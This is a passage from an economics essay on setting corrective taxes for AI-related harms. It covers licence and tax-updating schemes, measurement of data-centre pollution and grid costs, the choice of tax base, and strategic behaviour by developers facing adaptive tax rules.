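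Montero shows that the scheme fails if the regulator gives the licences away. If the developers exaggerated in their reports, they would get 3,200 dollars of value from the 40 units they use and 3,000 from selling 50 licences back. The total of 6,200 dollars is more than the 4,200 they would get by being honest or the 5,000 they would get with no regulation. Auctioning the licences may not solve the problem, because bidders can hold the price down by understating their demand. They would then still gain by exaggerating in their reports, since they could buy many licences cheaply and sell them back at a profit.

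Kwerel's scheme is also difficult to apply to AI because it needs a large number of firms. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, note that it relies on perfect competition in the licence market. In their alternative, a firm does best to report honestly whatever the others do. Its tax equals the total damage plus the other firms' costs, adjusted by an amount that its own report cannot change, so the firm wants to minimize the same total as society does.

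Montero reaches a similar result with an auction that gives back part of the revenue. In the milder world, a single developer would buy 60 licences at 40 dollars each and get back half of the 2,400 dollars. Its net payment would be 1,200 dollars, the same as under Kaplow and Shavell's schedule.

All of these schemes take the damage function as given. If the regulator believes the marginal external cost is (2/3)q when it is really 1.5q, it will issue 60 licences instead of 40 even if every developer reports honestly. Society loses the same 500 dollars as under the wrong tax.

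### Inferring what the tax costs those who pay it

A regulator can also use the response record to calculate how much a higher tax costs the developer and its customers. At a tax of 50 dollars per unit they use 50 units, so one more dollar of tax costs them about 50 dollars. As the tax rises from 40 to 60 dollars, these losses add up to 1,000 dollars, which matches the fall in their net benefit after tax from 1,800 to 800 dollars.

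Cesa-Bianchi, Colomboni and Kasy (2025), in *Adaptive Maximization of Social Welfare*, study a government that sets a tax repeatedly and learns from how people respond. In their basic model, one person arrives in each round and would pay at most v for a good, where v lies between 0 and 1. The government sets a tax of x, and the person buys if v is at least x. The government sees whether the person bought, but never sees v. Welfare in that round is the tax revenue plus λ times the buyer's gain, v − x, where λ is the weight the government puts on private gains.

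Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues judge a method of setting the tax by its *regret*, which is the total welfare that the best constant rate would have produced minus the total that the chosen rates produced. Some regret is unavoidable because the government has to try rates before it knows which is best. They prove that no method can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, and they give a method that matches this bound apart from a logarithmic factor.

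In a *multi-armed bandit*, the standard problem of learning by trial and error, the learner chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options and sees the reward each time. The learner's regret grows only as T^(1/2), so halving the average regret per round takes about four times as many rounds, compared with about eight times as many for the government.

The tax problem is harder because the government never observes private gains directly. To compare two promising rates, it has to know how many people buy at the rates in between, so it must keep trying those rates even when it already knows they are poor choices. A monopolist setting a price has an easier task because it observes its revenue, which is all it wants to maximize. The government can get back to T^(1/2) if buyers come from an unchanging population and welfare is a concave function of the tax, so its graph has no dips between peaks.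 It can then narrow down an interval that contains the best rate without trying rates outside it.

However, their welfare measure leaves out harm to outsiders. In the running example, with revenue and private gains weighted equally, it would favour no tax, because the two total 5,000 dollars without a tax and 4,200 with a tax of 40. If private gains count half as much as revenue, the best rate by this measure is 33.3 dollars. Each answer is the same in the milder and the harsher world. To arrive at a tax of 40 or 60, the regulator would have to subtract the harm in every round, and it would need another source for that figure.

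### Adjusting the rate until a target is met

Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, considered a tax that the government would repeatedly reset to the current marginal damage. They doubted that this process would always converge, and doubted even more that anyone could keep recalculating the damage. Maheshwari and colleagues have since shown when such a process converges, but recalculating the damage is still just as hard.

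Baumol and Oates proposed an easier method, in which the government chooses an acceptable level of pollution and raises the tax until pollution falls to that level. The government doesn't need to know the damage function, only whether pollution is above or below the target.

Baumol and Oates's main argument for a tax here is that it meets the target at the lowest cost. Suppose two developers each deploy 50 units, and each dollar of tax removes 0.8 units from the first and 0.2 from the second. A tax of 40 dollars removes 32 units from the first and 8 from the second, and the developers lose 800 dollars of benefit in total. If the regulator instead ordered each to cut 20 units, they would lose 1,250 dollars. Baumol and Oates cite a comparison in which a uniform charge would have met a water quality standard at only about half the cost of direct controls.

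Switzerland's levy on heating fuels works much as they suggested. The *Federal Act of 23 December 2011 on the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* sets the levy at 36 francs per tonne of CO2, and lets the government raise it to at most 120 francs if the country misses its interim targets. The *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions*, as reproduced by droit-bilingue.ch, fixes the steps in advance:

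| Increase takes effect | Emissions from heating fuels, as a share of 1990 | New rate per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | above 79% in 2012 | 60 francs |
| 2016 | above 76% in 2014 | 72 francs |
| 2016 | above 78% in 2014 | 84 francs |
| 2018 | above 73% in 2016 | 96 francs |
| 2018 | above 76% in 2016 | 120 francs |
| 2022 | above 67% in 2020 | 120 francs |

According to the Federal Office for the Environment's *Imposition of the CO2 levy on thermal fuels*, Switzerland missed the target at all four checks, so the levy rose each time. Le News' *Swiss CO2 taxes to rise in 2022* (2021) reports that at the last check emissions had fallen by 31 percent, just short of the 33 percent target, so the levy rose from 96 francs to 120.

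The levy has reached its legal maximum of 120 francs, where it remained in September 2025, according to the Federal Office for the Environment's *CO₂ levy*. The Swiss Times' *Parliament backs new attempt to revise CO2 Act* reports that a left-wing and green minority wanted to allow 180 francs, but both chambers kept the rate at 120. Missing the target four times in a row may mean that each rate was too low, or that households replace their boilers slowly, in which case a government that waited longer could have met the target at a lower rate. Swissinfo reports that the government now wants a new emissions trading system, under which it would fix the number of emission rights and reduce it every year.

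Singapore does the same for road traffic. The Land Transport Authority has charged drivers electronically since 1998 and reviews the charges about every three months. It aims for speeds of 45 to 65 kilometres an hour on expressways and 20 to 30 on main city roads. It raises the charge, usually by one Singapore dollar, when traffic is slower than that, and lowers it when traffic is faster. Speed is a much more direct measure of harm than tonnes of CO2, because the harm drivers cause one another is delay. But the speed ranges are meant to let as many vehicles as possible through per hour, not to weigh the value of each trip against the delay it causes.

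A regulator of AI that aimed for 60 units would arrive at a tax of 40 dollars in both worlds. In the harsher world it would hit its target exactly but lose 500 dollars a round. Baumol and Oates call their standards "somewhat arbitrary" and would use them sparingly, where the harm is plainly large and firms can reduce it at modest cost.

The price of meeting a target is still useful to know. Once the regulator has learned that the sixtieth unit is worth 40 dollars, it only has to judge whether that unit does more or less than 40 dollars of harm. In the harsher world it does 90 dollars of harm, and a panel of experts might recognize that the harm exceeds 40 dollars even if they could never agree on a damage function. Baumol and Oates suggest tightening the standard if it is cheap to meet. They note that if the government's judgments of cost and benefit are reasonably accurate, repeated revisions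 should lead to the same result as a Pigouvian tax, provided that there is only one best outcome. This is probably the most practical use an AI regulator could make of developers' responses.

### When developers' choices depend on the harm

The two worlds look alike because the harm does not affect the developer's choice. If something connects the harm to that choice, the regulator can learn about the harm by observing the choice.

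Kaplow and Shavell mention one such connection, that harm and private benefit might vary together. They think this unlikely for pollution, since the way a pollutant affects the body has little to do with the cost of reducing emissions. AI may be different, because a model that is better at writing software is worth more both to honest customers and to people who write malware. Suppose the private marginal benefit were always 150 − q in the harsher world and 100 − q in the milder one. The regulator could then tell the two worlds apart after a single round, but it would first have to discover this pattern using earlier models whose harm somebody had measured.

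Making the developer pay for the harm it causes ties the amount it deploys more directly to that harm. Suppose there is no tax, but the developer has to compensate everyone it harms. It deploys until one more unit is worth no more than the compensation it expects to pay for that unit, which happens at 60 units in the milder world and 40 in the harsher one. If the regulator knows the private marginal benefit from earlier tax rounds, it can work out the developer's estimate of the harm. A developer that stops at 40 units must expect the last one to do 60 dollars of harm.

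Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, argues for liability on the related ground that the state does not need to estimate the expected harm. But injurers may escape being sued. If the developer pays compensation for only half of the harm in the harsher world, it behaves as though the marginal external cost were 0.75q and deploys 57 units. A regulator that overlooked the missing lawsuits would probably conclude that it was in the milder world, where the developer would deploy 60. Shavell recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only to make up for the suits that nobody brings, but the state has to estimate the harm to set that tax. A developer that underestimates the harm will also deploy too much, which the regulator could mistake for evidence that the harm is small.

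If the developer buys insurance against these claims, the insurer has to price the harm in advance. Suppose it charges 44 dollars to cover the sixtieth unit and normally adds 10% to expected claims for costs and profit. The regulator can infer that the insurer expects 40 dollars of claims. The insurer has good reason to estimate carefully, since it loses money if the premium is too low and loses the customer if it is too high. But the premium reflects only the claims the policy covers. If the insurer caps its payouts or excludes a type of harm, the premium falls although the harm stays the same.

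### What injured parties would pay to stop the harm

People who suffer the harm could also reveal its size by how much they would pay to prevent it. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if the law is clear about who has the right to decide, and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the best outcome by themselves.

Suppose that all the harm in the running example falls on one company, and that the developer has the right to deploy as much as it likes. The hundredth unit is worth almost nothing to the developer, so the company can pay it a small sum to give that unit up. The company keeps buying out units as long as each costs less than the harm it does. It stops when 60 units are left in the milder world and 40 in the harsher one, so a regulator watching the deal could tell the worlds apart by the number of units left. The total payment would not reliably show how much harm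 was avoided. In the milder world, it could be as little as 800 dollars, the value the developer gives up, while the harm falls by 2,133 dollars.

Textbook versions of this argument assume that both sides already know what every outcome is worth to them. In *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) ask whether the argument still holds when both sides have to learn these values. In their model, an upstream and a downstream player each choose one of K actions in every round. The upstream player's average reward depends only on its own action, while the downstream player's depends on both. Neither player knows these averages at first, and each round gives them only a noisy sample.

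Learning does not help without payments, because an upstream player that learns well ends up taking its own preferred action in almost every round. If that action is not the best for the two players together, society loses roughly the same amount each time, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the downstream player responds as well as it can. In the harsher world, the developer would settle at 100 units and society would lose $4,500 a round.

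Scheid and colleagues give the upstream player the right to choose its action, and let the downstream player offer it money to take a particular one. The smallest sufficient offer equals what the upstream player loses by not taking its preferred action. The downstream player finds this amount by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. It holds each offer steady for a batch of rounds, because the upstream player is still learning and sometimes makes mistakes. It then raises the offer if the upstream player mostly refused, and lowers it if the upstream player mostly accepted. Once it has an estimate for every action, it adds a safety margin, counts the payments as a cost, and uses an ordinary bandit method to find the best pair of actions.

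When both players use a standard learning method, total regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The downstream player can't learn faster than the upstream player, because it has to infer the right payments from the upstream player's choices.

The process may be very slow. Scheid and colleagues simulated it with two firms, ten possible actions and five million rounds, which would take more than 13,000 years at one decision a day. The upstream firm did best with an output of 5, but the two firms together did best when it produced 8, so in this test extra output benefited the downstream firm rather than harming it. Payments moved the upstream firm's output towards 8.

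### Harm spread over millions of people

This works best when one organization bears most of the harm and can trace it to its source. A bank that reimburses its customers for voice-cloning fraud might be in that position if it could tell which AI service the fraudsters had used. Even then, bargaining can fail to produce the best outcome, as it did in a study, cited by Scheid and colleagues, of Danish waterworks that could pay farmers to pollute less. According to the study, strategic behaviour and unequal information were among the reasons.

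Many AI harms fall on people who each lose very little. In the harsher world, the hundredth unit does 150 dollars of harm, and the developer would give it up for about 50 cents. If the harm falls equally on a million people, each loses about a sixtieth of a cent. Nobody would pay 50 cents to avoid that, and everyone would rather let somebody else pay. A regulator that measured harm by what people offered to pay would conclude that the capability was harmless.

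If the public holds the right instead, the developer needs permission from a million people, any one of whom could refuse or demand an enormous sum. Baumol and Oates thought such voluntary agreements were possible only in small groups, and could not imagine the residents of a large city bargaining over smog. In *Mechanism Design for the Environment*, Baliga and Maskin (2003) argue that when nobody can be excluded from a harm such as pollution, an efficient outcome requires forcing people to take part in the scheme that sets its level. Scheid and colleagues leave open the case of more than two players.

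One form of compulsory scheme is a survey that attaches payments to people's answers. Sinn (1993) describes payment rules, devised by the economist Edward Clarke and others, under which people who misstate how much pollution harms them only hurt themselves. In Clarke's version, a person pays only if their answer changes the decision, and the payment equals what the change costs everyone else. This removes the reason to exaggerate. But among a million people, hardly anyone's answer will change the decision, so few have much reason to think hard about their answer. Many also won't know how much they have been harmed. Someone whose job application an AI system rejected unfairly may never find out that a system was involved.

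People could also bargain through an organization that represents them. In *Taxation and AI* (2025), Kasy discusses the data that people share with AI companies. Machine learning finds patterns across many people, so most of the harms and benefits of sharing one person's data fall on others. Kasy notes that a Pigouvian tax is the conventional answer, asks how anyone could sensibly set its level, and suggests that collective control of data, through bodies such as data trusts, may work better. Such a trust could overcome individuals' reluctance to pay, but it would still have to estimate its members' losses before deciding what to ask for.

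## Measuring the harm and choosing what to tax

Since the regulator can't infer the external cost from what developers deploy, and bargaining rarely reveals it, somebody has to measure it directly. A *harm signal* is any measurement of external cost that does not come from a developer's choice of quantity. The quality of these signals depends heavily on the harm. Economists can price the pollution from a data centre's electricity to within a factor of two or three, but there seems to be no comparable figure for AI-written scams or fake news articles.

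### Pollution from power stations

*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates that about 2,800 American data centres used 251 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and that pollution from generating it caused 24.6 billion dollars of damage. That is roughly 100 dollars of damage per megawatt-hour, and an American home uses about one megawatt-hour a month.

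Muller estimated each data centre's electricity use by assuming that it ran at 55 percent of its power capacity, then multiplied that use by the average emissions rate of power stations in that part of the grid. He used a model of the atmosphere to predict how much more fine dust people in each county would breathe, and medical studies to convert the dust into early deaths. He valued each death at about 10 million dollars and each ton of CO2 at 190 dollars of damage. The damage comes to about 18 dollars per megawatt-hour from local air pollution and about 80 from greenhouse gases.

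Muller puts the total damage at 10 to 33 billion dollars. The top of that range assumes that data centres run harder, which raises electricity use and damage in the same proportion and so does not change a tax per megawatt-hour. But using a study that finds dust to be deadlier raises the damage to about 122 dollars per megawatt-hour, and using an older value of 50 dollars for a ton of CO2 lowers it to about 39. The Biden administration published the older and newer carbon values two years apart. A regulator that followed the official figure would have more than doubled its tax in that time without any change in what the data centres did.

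A Pigouvian tax should also reflect the damage from one additional megawatt-hour, not the average damage per megawatt-hour. Nuclear plants and wind farms usually run whether or not a new data centre opens, so the extra power often comes from gas or coal. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, use emission rates for that extra power. Their figures for data centres opening between 2024 and 2030 work out to about half a ton of CO2 and 8 dollars of local pollution damage per megawatt-hour. At 190 dollars per ton of CO2, the total is again about 100 dollars per megawatt-hour, but the local part is less than half of Muller's.

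The damage also varies by place. Among the ten states where data centres cause the most damage, Muller's figures range from $66 per megawatt-hour in Oregon to $152 in Iowa, so a single national rate would be too high in Oregon and too low in Iowa. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues doubt that steering data centres to cleaner places would help much, because 97 percent of the projected growth in pollution comes from the amount of new capacity. But that figure is based on where companies already plan to build, so it doesn't show where they would build if the tax were more than twice as high in Iowa as in Oregon.

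The meter reading is available almost at once, but the illnesses follow over years and the climate damage over decades. Nobody can trace a particular death to a particular data centre, so the regulator has to calculate this harm rather than observe it. Software can speed up the calculation. *Predicting Public Health Impacts of Electricity Usage* (2025) presents a model that forecasts the fuel mix, the resulting pollution and its health cost, so that users can shift their demand to cleaner hours. However, if the assumed value of a ton of CO2 is wrong, calculating faster does not fix the error, and every later round of the tax repeats it. The regulator can correct the value only when climate scientists and economists revise their estimates.

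### Other people's electricity bills

Electricity bills are easier to observe than pollution damage, but it is harder to say how much of a bill is an external cost. PJM runs the grid in 13 American states. Its wholesale cost was 116.53 dollars per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, and Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes 10.48 dollars of that to data centres. Utility Dive (2026) explains that the 10.48 dollars covers only the capacity market, where power stations earn money for being available, and leaves out any effect on energy or transmission prices.

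The regulator couldn't use 10.48 dollars as a tax rate, because it is the extra cost of every megawatt-hour, whoever uses it, not the cost that each data-centre megawatt-hour imposes on others. This extra cost is also largely a pecuniary externality.

Researchers disagree even about whether data centres raise household electricity prices. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, reports a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania estimate that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by 1.70 dollars per megawatt-hour. The research institute EPRI finds in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) that doubling data-centre capacity lowered household prices by about 4 percent. A likely reason is that the grid's fixed costs are spread over more sales.

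EPRI's data end in 2024, and conditions may have changed since. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026) reports that household prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 but rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. New customers can lower everyone's bills while the grid has spare capacity and raise them once it runs short. If this happens, the marginal external cost changes sign as deployment grows, and an estimate from the earlier period is a poor guide to the later one.

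Finding the external part of the bill requires separating prices from unpaid costs. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 371 data-center projects announced in Texas. In its main case, they add $16.40 to each megawatt-hour that households use, with a range of $9.20 to $18.70 depending on where new gas plants go and how customers share the cost of the grid. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase. The other 32 percent, about $5, pays for transmission and is the part that most resembles an external cost.

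Two Cornell researchers, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You, have estimated the unpaid costs directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), they find that data centres caused 8.25 billion dollars of infrastructure costs on four large grids in 2025 and paid 38 percent of them, leaving 5.13 billion dollars to be paid mostly by residents. Dividing this by all the electricity in Muller's national total gives about 20 dollars per megawatt-hour. The true average must be higher, because the national total includes electricity used outside the four grids. The cost of the next megawatt-hour could also differ from the average, since it might need no new equipment or might make a utility build a new line.

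The timing of capacity costs also complicates a tax. SMNewsNet's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs Across Maryland* (2026) reports that data centres accounted for about $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in PJM's July 2026 auction. That auction covers power from June 2028 to May 2029, so customers start paying about two years after it. Utility Dive reports that in the December 2025 auction, unbuilt data centres accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres. These costs depend on how much capacity people expect data centres to need, so a tax on the electricity they use today would miss most of the cause.

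### Two charges that already exist

Ohio's 85 percent rule, described earlier, is a charge on reserved capacity. Suppose a data centre contracts for 100 megawatts and uses 60. It pays for 85, so other customers could have to cover the cost of 15 unused megawatts instead of 40. A company that expects to use 60 megawatts would do better to contract for about 71, since 85 percent of 71 is about 60. The utility then gets a more accurate forecast and builds less.

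The tariff doesn't price other harms, though. A data centre owes the same minimum whether its power comes from coal or wind, and using more electricity below that minimum doesn't raise its capacity payment. Because the payment depends on the contract and not on measured damage to outsiders, the tariff recovers a cost but isn't a Pigouvian tax.

Virginia instead taxes the electricity that data centres use. Faivre and Cen describe its 2026 measure as apparently the first American tax tied directly to that consumption, but they do not report a rate or an estimate of the harm behind it. By Muller's figures, data centres in Virginia do about 92 dollars of damage per megawatt-hour, 19 of it through local air pollution, and the average commercial price of electricity there is 95 dollars. A Pigouvian tax on the full damage would almost double the price of electricity. A tax of 5 dollars per megawatt-hour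 would cover about a twentieth of the damage.

Faivre and Cen warn against taxing damage that other environmental charges already cover. That overlap is small on the PJM grid, which serves most of Virginia. Monitoring Analytics finds that CO2 costs accounted for $2.34 per megawatt-hour of the energy price there in the first half of 2026.

### Fraud, cyberattacks and public debate

Faivre and Cen's survey covers cyberattacks and misinformation, but it gives no dollar figure for either. To calculate the average harm per token from fraud, the regulator would need to know how much victims lost, how much of that loss would not have happened without AI, and how many tokens AI providers sold. Suppose that victims lose 1 billion dollars a year to frauds that involve AI, that 30 percent of the loss would not have happened without it, and that providers sell 300 trillion tokens a year. The average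 harm is then 1 dollar per million tokens. It would be 33 cents if the share were 10 percent, and 2 dollars if the share were 60 percent. Investigators would find it very hard to determine which share is correct, because criminals rarely disclose what they would have done without AI.

Even a perfect estimate of the average harm per million tokens would be the right tax only if the next million tokens went to the same mix of customers. An honest customer does no harm with a million tokens, but a fraudster may do thousands of dollars of harm and would hardly notice a tax of 1 dollar. Data on harm are also late and incomplete, because a company may discover a break-in only months later and never learn which model the attackers used. For now, one could at best estimate the expected cost of a particular kind of misuse, and only where a provider's records let investigators connect accounts to losses.

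The effects on public debate are even harder to measure. Faivre and Cen distinguish the cost of checking information before using it from the cost of correcting decisions that relied on false AI output. A survey could count the hours newsrooms spend on checking, and the wages for those hours would give a minimum for the checking cost. But the loss of trust has no agreed unit or price, and it could build up over many years and from many causes. AI can also help people check a claim or understand an opposing view, so the regulator might not know whether one more unit of deployment does net harm. No one can currently state a marginal external cost for these effects.

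Faivre and Cen object to putting any price on privacy and discrimination harms. A tax on each discriminatory decision suggests that discrimination is acceptable for anyone who can pay. Courts do put dollar figures on such harms when they award damages, but they also declare the conduct unlawful, which a tax does not.

### Why a proxy can mislead

A regulator that has a figure for the harm must still choose the *tax base*, the thing it counts and taxes. This is usually a proxy such as tokens or electricity, and taxing a proxy may give the developer no reason to make its product safer.

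In the running example, the best tax is 40 dollars per unit and the developer deploys 60 units. Suppose the developer discovers a safeguard, such as better screening of suspicious customers, that costs 5 dollars per unit and halves the harm of each unit. At 60 units, the last unit would then do 20 dollars of harm instead of 40. Under a flat tax of 40 dollars per unit, the developer would pay 5 dollars for the safeguard and still owe 40 in tax, so it leaves the safeguard out. If the regulator taxes the harm itself, spending 5 dollars on the safeguard cuts the tax on that last unit by 20 dollars, so the developer adopts it.

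Society also gains from the safeguard. Another unit is now worth 95 − q dollars and does (1/3)q dollars of harm, so the best quantity rises to about 71 units and the net benefit to society rises from 3,000 to about 3,384 dollars. Society misses that gain under the flat tax, even though the tax rate was exactly right before anyone invented the safeguard.

Revising the flat rate after each round may still give developers too little incentive to reduce harm. If ten equal developers pay the same rate and one of them halves its harm, total harm falls by 5 percent and the regulator lowers the rate from 40 to 38 dollars. That developer spends 5 dollars per unit to save 2, while its nine rivals save 2 dollars per unit without spending anything. A separate rate for each developer would restore the incentive, but the regulator would have to measure each developer's harm separately.

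Alternatively, the regulator could give a discount to developers whose models pass a safety test. Faivre and Cen warn that under such discounts, firms may pass the test while changing little about the risk. In the example, a developer that could pass by spending 3 dollars on the test questions alone would get a 20-dollar discount for 2 dollars less than the real safeguard costs.

Taxing recorded incidents comes closest to taxing harm, but it also rewards developers for hiding incidents. If the developer could hide half of its incidents at a cost of 2 dollars per unit, it would save the same 20 dollars in tax and outsiders would be no safer. This tax base works best when someone other than the developer, such as an insurer or a hospital, records the incidents.

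| Tax base | Who can count it | Harm it follows most closely | How to cut the tax but not the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | AI provider or cloud company | Misuse, if each token does similar harm | Encode the same text in fewer tokens |
| Computing power | Cloud company | Electricity use, roughly | Do the same harmful task with less computation |
| Electricity | Utility | Pollution from power stations | Move to an untaxed supply that is just as dirty |
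| Revenue | Tax authority | None directly | Book AI income as other income |
| Recorded incidents | Victims, insurers, investigators | Misuse that leaves evidence | Conceal incidents |

Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens or on calls to a model does not cover its training. A tax on cloud computing covers training, but it encourages large companies to build their own data centres. A tax on electricity covers training, use and company-owned data centres.

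### How a token tax would work

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the most detailed proposal, a surcharge on the tokens that AI providers sell. Its main aims are to replace lost wage taxes and to give revenue to countries that use AI but do not host it. Providers would pay a percentage of what they bill for tokens. Providers below a certain revenue would be exempt, as would sales to other businesses.

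Providers know how many tokens they process and the tax authority doesn't, so Irwin and colleagues give the job of checking to the cloud companies that run the models. They propose three stages:

1. In a *black-box audit*, the cloud company compares the provider's reported token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model. The provider could still cheat by dividing the same text into a different number of tokens, secretly substituting a cheaper model, or using hidden tokens while the model reasons.
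2. If that check fails, the provider pays a *norm rate*, which assumes that each run used the average number of tokens for that kind of model and language. An independent commission would keep the averages up to date.
3. If the norm rate fails too, a *white-box audit* requires the provider to show outside auditors how the model generated its output. This is a last resort because it exposes trade secrets.

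Irwin and colleagues concede that black-box audits and norm rates are unsolved problems, so for now only the last resort would work. The norm rate also weakens a corrective tax's incentive, because a provider taxed on the average run saves nothing by making its own runs shorter. A company that runs a freely available model on its own chips has no cloud company to check it. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, but both would take time to set up.

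They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing power because a token tax is supposed to stay the same when models become more efficient. If a provider learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation, a tax on computation falls by half, although the tokens replace as much human work as before. But the token tax they propose is a percentage of the bill, so it also falls if competition passes the saving on to customers. Only a fixed charge per token would stay the same.

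If a task comes to need less computation, whether the tax on it should fall depends on the harm. Half the computation uses roughly half the electricity, so a tax on pollution should halve. A tax on misuse should stay the same, because a scam letter does as much damage however little computation went into it. No single tax base can do both, which is a good argument for taxing electricity separately from whatever the regulator does about misuse.

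### Objections to taxing AI use

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* that taxes on tokens, computing power or automation punish firms for becoming more productive and would hurt small firms most. It compares these taxes to a tax on tractors. The objection is strong against a tax meant to raise money. Economists generally advise against taxing what businesses buy to produce other things, because firms then switch to more expensive methods. That is also a reason for Irwin and colleagues to exempt sales to businesses.

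A Pigouvian tax is different, because the method that looks cheap to the firm is not cheap once the harm to outsiders is included. Exempting small firms or business customers then becomes a problem, since a megawatt-hour pollutes just as much when a small firm uses it, and a model does as much harm when a business customer misuses it as when a private customer does. But ITIF's objection applies in full if the regulator has no good estimate of the harm, because a tax on a poor proxy would discourage useful work for little benefit.

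Another difficulty is deciding what counts as AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether a company that adjusts somebody else's model is a developer, and whether the electricity used by a search engine counts if the search results later help train a model. Firms would relabel their activities to stay outside any definition. One option Faivre and Cen consider is to tax companies that advertise their products as AI, which would at least discourage exaggerated claims.

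For electricity, the regulator can avoid defining AI by taxing every data centre. Muller attributes about 15 percent of data centres' energy to AI, while cryptocurrency mining uses 20 percent and causes a quarter of the damage. A tax on AI alone would leave other data centres untaxed, including some that pollute more. For misuse, the regulator needs some definition of AI, because the harm comes from what the model can do.

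Users and providers can also change how they use AI so that they pay less tax on the same activity. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, a post by the blogger thezvi from the GPT-4 period, criticized a proposed tax on each call to a model. With a tax of 10 cents per call, a user with ten questions would save 90 cents by sending them together. Users would also prefer the most powerful model available, because it gets more done per call, and thezvi considered that the more dangerous direction. He suggested taxing computation instead, especially in large training runs.

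A tax on tokens removes the reason to bundle questions, but it gives providers a reason to encode text in fewer tokens. If the charge per token is fixed, a provider that redesigned its encoding so that 1,000 tokens became 800 would owe a fifth less tax on the same text. Irwin and colleagues are not worried by this because they expect more efficient encoding to save energy. That is a fair reply if the tax is meant to reduce electricity use, but not if it is meant to reduce fraud, because a fraudulent letter does the same harm whether the model wrote it in 1,000 tokens or 800.

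## Developers who hold back or move deployment to lower the rate

Even a regulator that measures the harm well and taxes the right thing needs developers to treat the rate as fixed. The update rule sets the next rate based on current deployment, so a large developer that knows the rule can cut its future tax by deploying less now.

### What holding back is worth

Suppose there is one developer and two rounds. The tax is 40 dollars now, and the step size is 1, so the next tax will be the marginal external cost at today's quantity, (2/3)q. The developer values a dollar of next round's profit half as much as a dollar of profit today.

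A developer that ignored the rule would deploy 60 units in both rounds. Giving up the sixtieth unit costs it almost nothing, because that unit is worth barely more than the tax. But deploying one unit fewer lowers the next tax by 67 cents on each of about 60 units. That saves about 40 dollars, which the developer values at 20. It therefore keeps holding back until

60 − q = ½ × (2/3) × (100 − (2/3)q).

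The left side of the equation is today's profit on one more unit, and the right side is half of what that unit adds to the next tax bill. The two sides are equal at 34.3 units. The next tax is then 22.9 dollars, and the developer deploys 77.1 units.

| | Deployed now | Next tax | Deployed next | Developer's weighted profit | Society's loss, both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the rate as given | 60 | 40 | 60 | 2,700 | 0 |
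| Holds back, step size 1 | 34.3 | 22.9 | 77.1 | 2,957 | 796 |
| Holds back, step size 0.5 | 49.4 | 36.5 | 63.5 | 2,753 | 104 |

Society loses first from too little deployment and then from too much. With a step size of 0.5, the amount deployed today affects the next tax rate half as much, so the developer holds back much less.

With no last round, holding back can become permanent. If the developer gives each round half the weight of the one before and the step size is 0.5, the tax settles at 35.3 dollars and the developer deploys 52.9 units. The tax equals the marginal external cost at that quantity, as the rule requires, but the developer still declines to deploy one more unit, which would be worth 47.1 dollars to it. With a step size of 1, the same developer would do best to alternate forever between 40 units when the tax is 40 dollars and 60 units when it is 26.7 dollars.

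Slow updating also protects less than the two-round case suggests, because a rate that falls slowly stays low for longer. If the regulator revised the tax every month, a developer might weight each round at 99 percent of the one before. The developer would then settle at 43.1 units with a step size of 0.5, and at 44.0 with a step size of 0.1.

### Models and experiments from pollution control

Economists have studied this behaviour mainly in polluting firms. Karp and Livernois (1994), in *Using Automatic Tax Changes to Control Pollution Emissions*, analysed a rule that aims at a fixed quantity. Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013), in *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies*, restate the rule and test it on students:

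next rate = old rate + α × (total emissions − target)

α is the amount by which the rate rises for each unit of emissions above the target, and the rate can't fall below zero. In theory, emissions settle exactly at the target even if firms are strategic, but the tax settles too low.

Suppose the regulator aims for 60 units and α is 50 cents. A developer that halves the weight of each successive round will settle at 60 units and a tax of 10 dollars instead of 40. At that tax, one more unit would bring it about 30 dollars of profit. But it would also raise the tax on each of the 60 units by 50 cents in every later round, which costs 30 dollars a round. The developer counts those later costs as 15 dollars, then 7.50, and so on, for a total of 30 dollars, which cancels the gain.

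Developers deploy the right quantity, but the government collects 600 dollars a round instead of 2,400. The regulator would also conclude that the sixtieth unit is worth 10 dollars when it is worth 40, and so lose the most useful information it could have learned from developers' responses.

Vossler and colleagues tested this rule on 32 groups of four students. Each student chose an output between 0 and 24, and would have earned the most at about 20 without a tax. The target was 12 per student, and the instructions didn't mention pollution. By the later rounds, average output was 11.98. The tax averaged 1,266 in the experiment's currency, whereas it would have been 2,400 if everyone had taken the rate as given.

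The design of the tax had a large effect on the final rate. Fast updating lowered it by about 450, a low starting rate by about 530, and charging each student for the whole group's output by about 650. The final rate was close to the correct one when updating was slow, the starting rate was high and each student was taxed on their own output.

Students also had a reason to let others hold back instead. In one version of the game, four students who all held back would in theory earn $21.44 each. If one stopped, that student would earn $23.14 and the other three would earn $18.54 each. An AI developer that held back would likewise lower its rivals' taxes. But large companies have far more at stake than these students did, and more time to study the rule.

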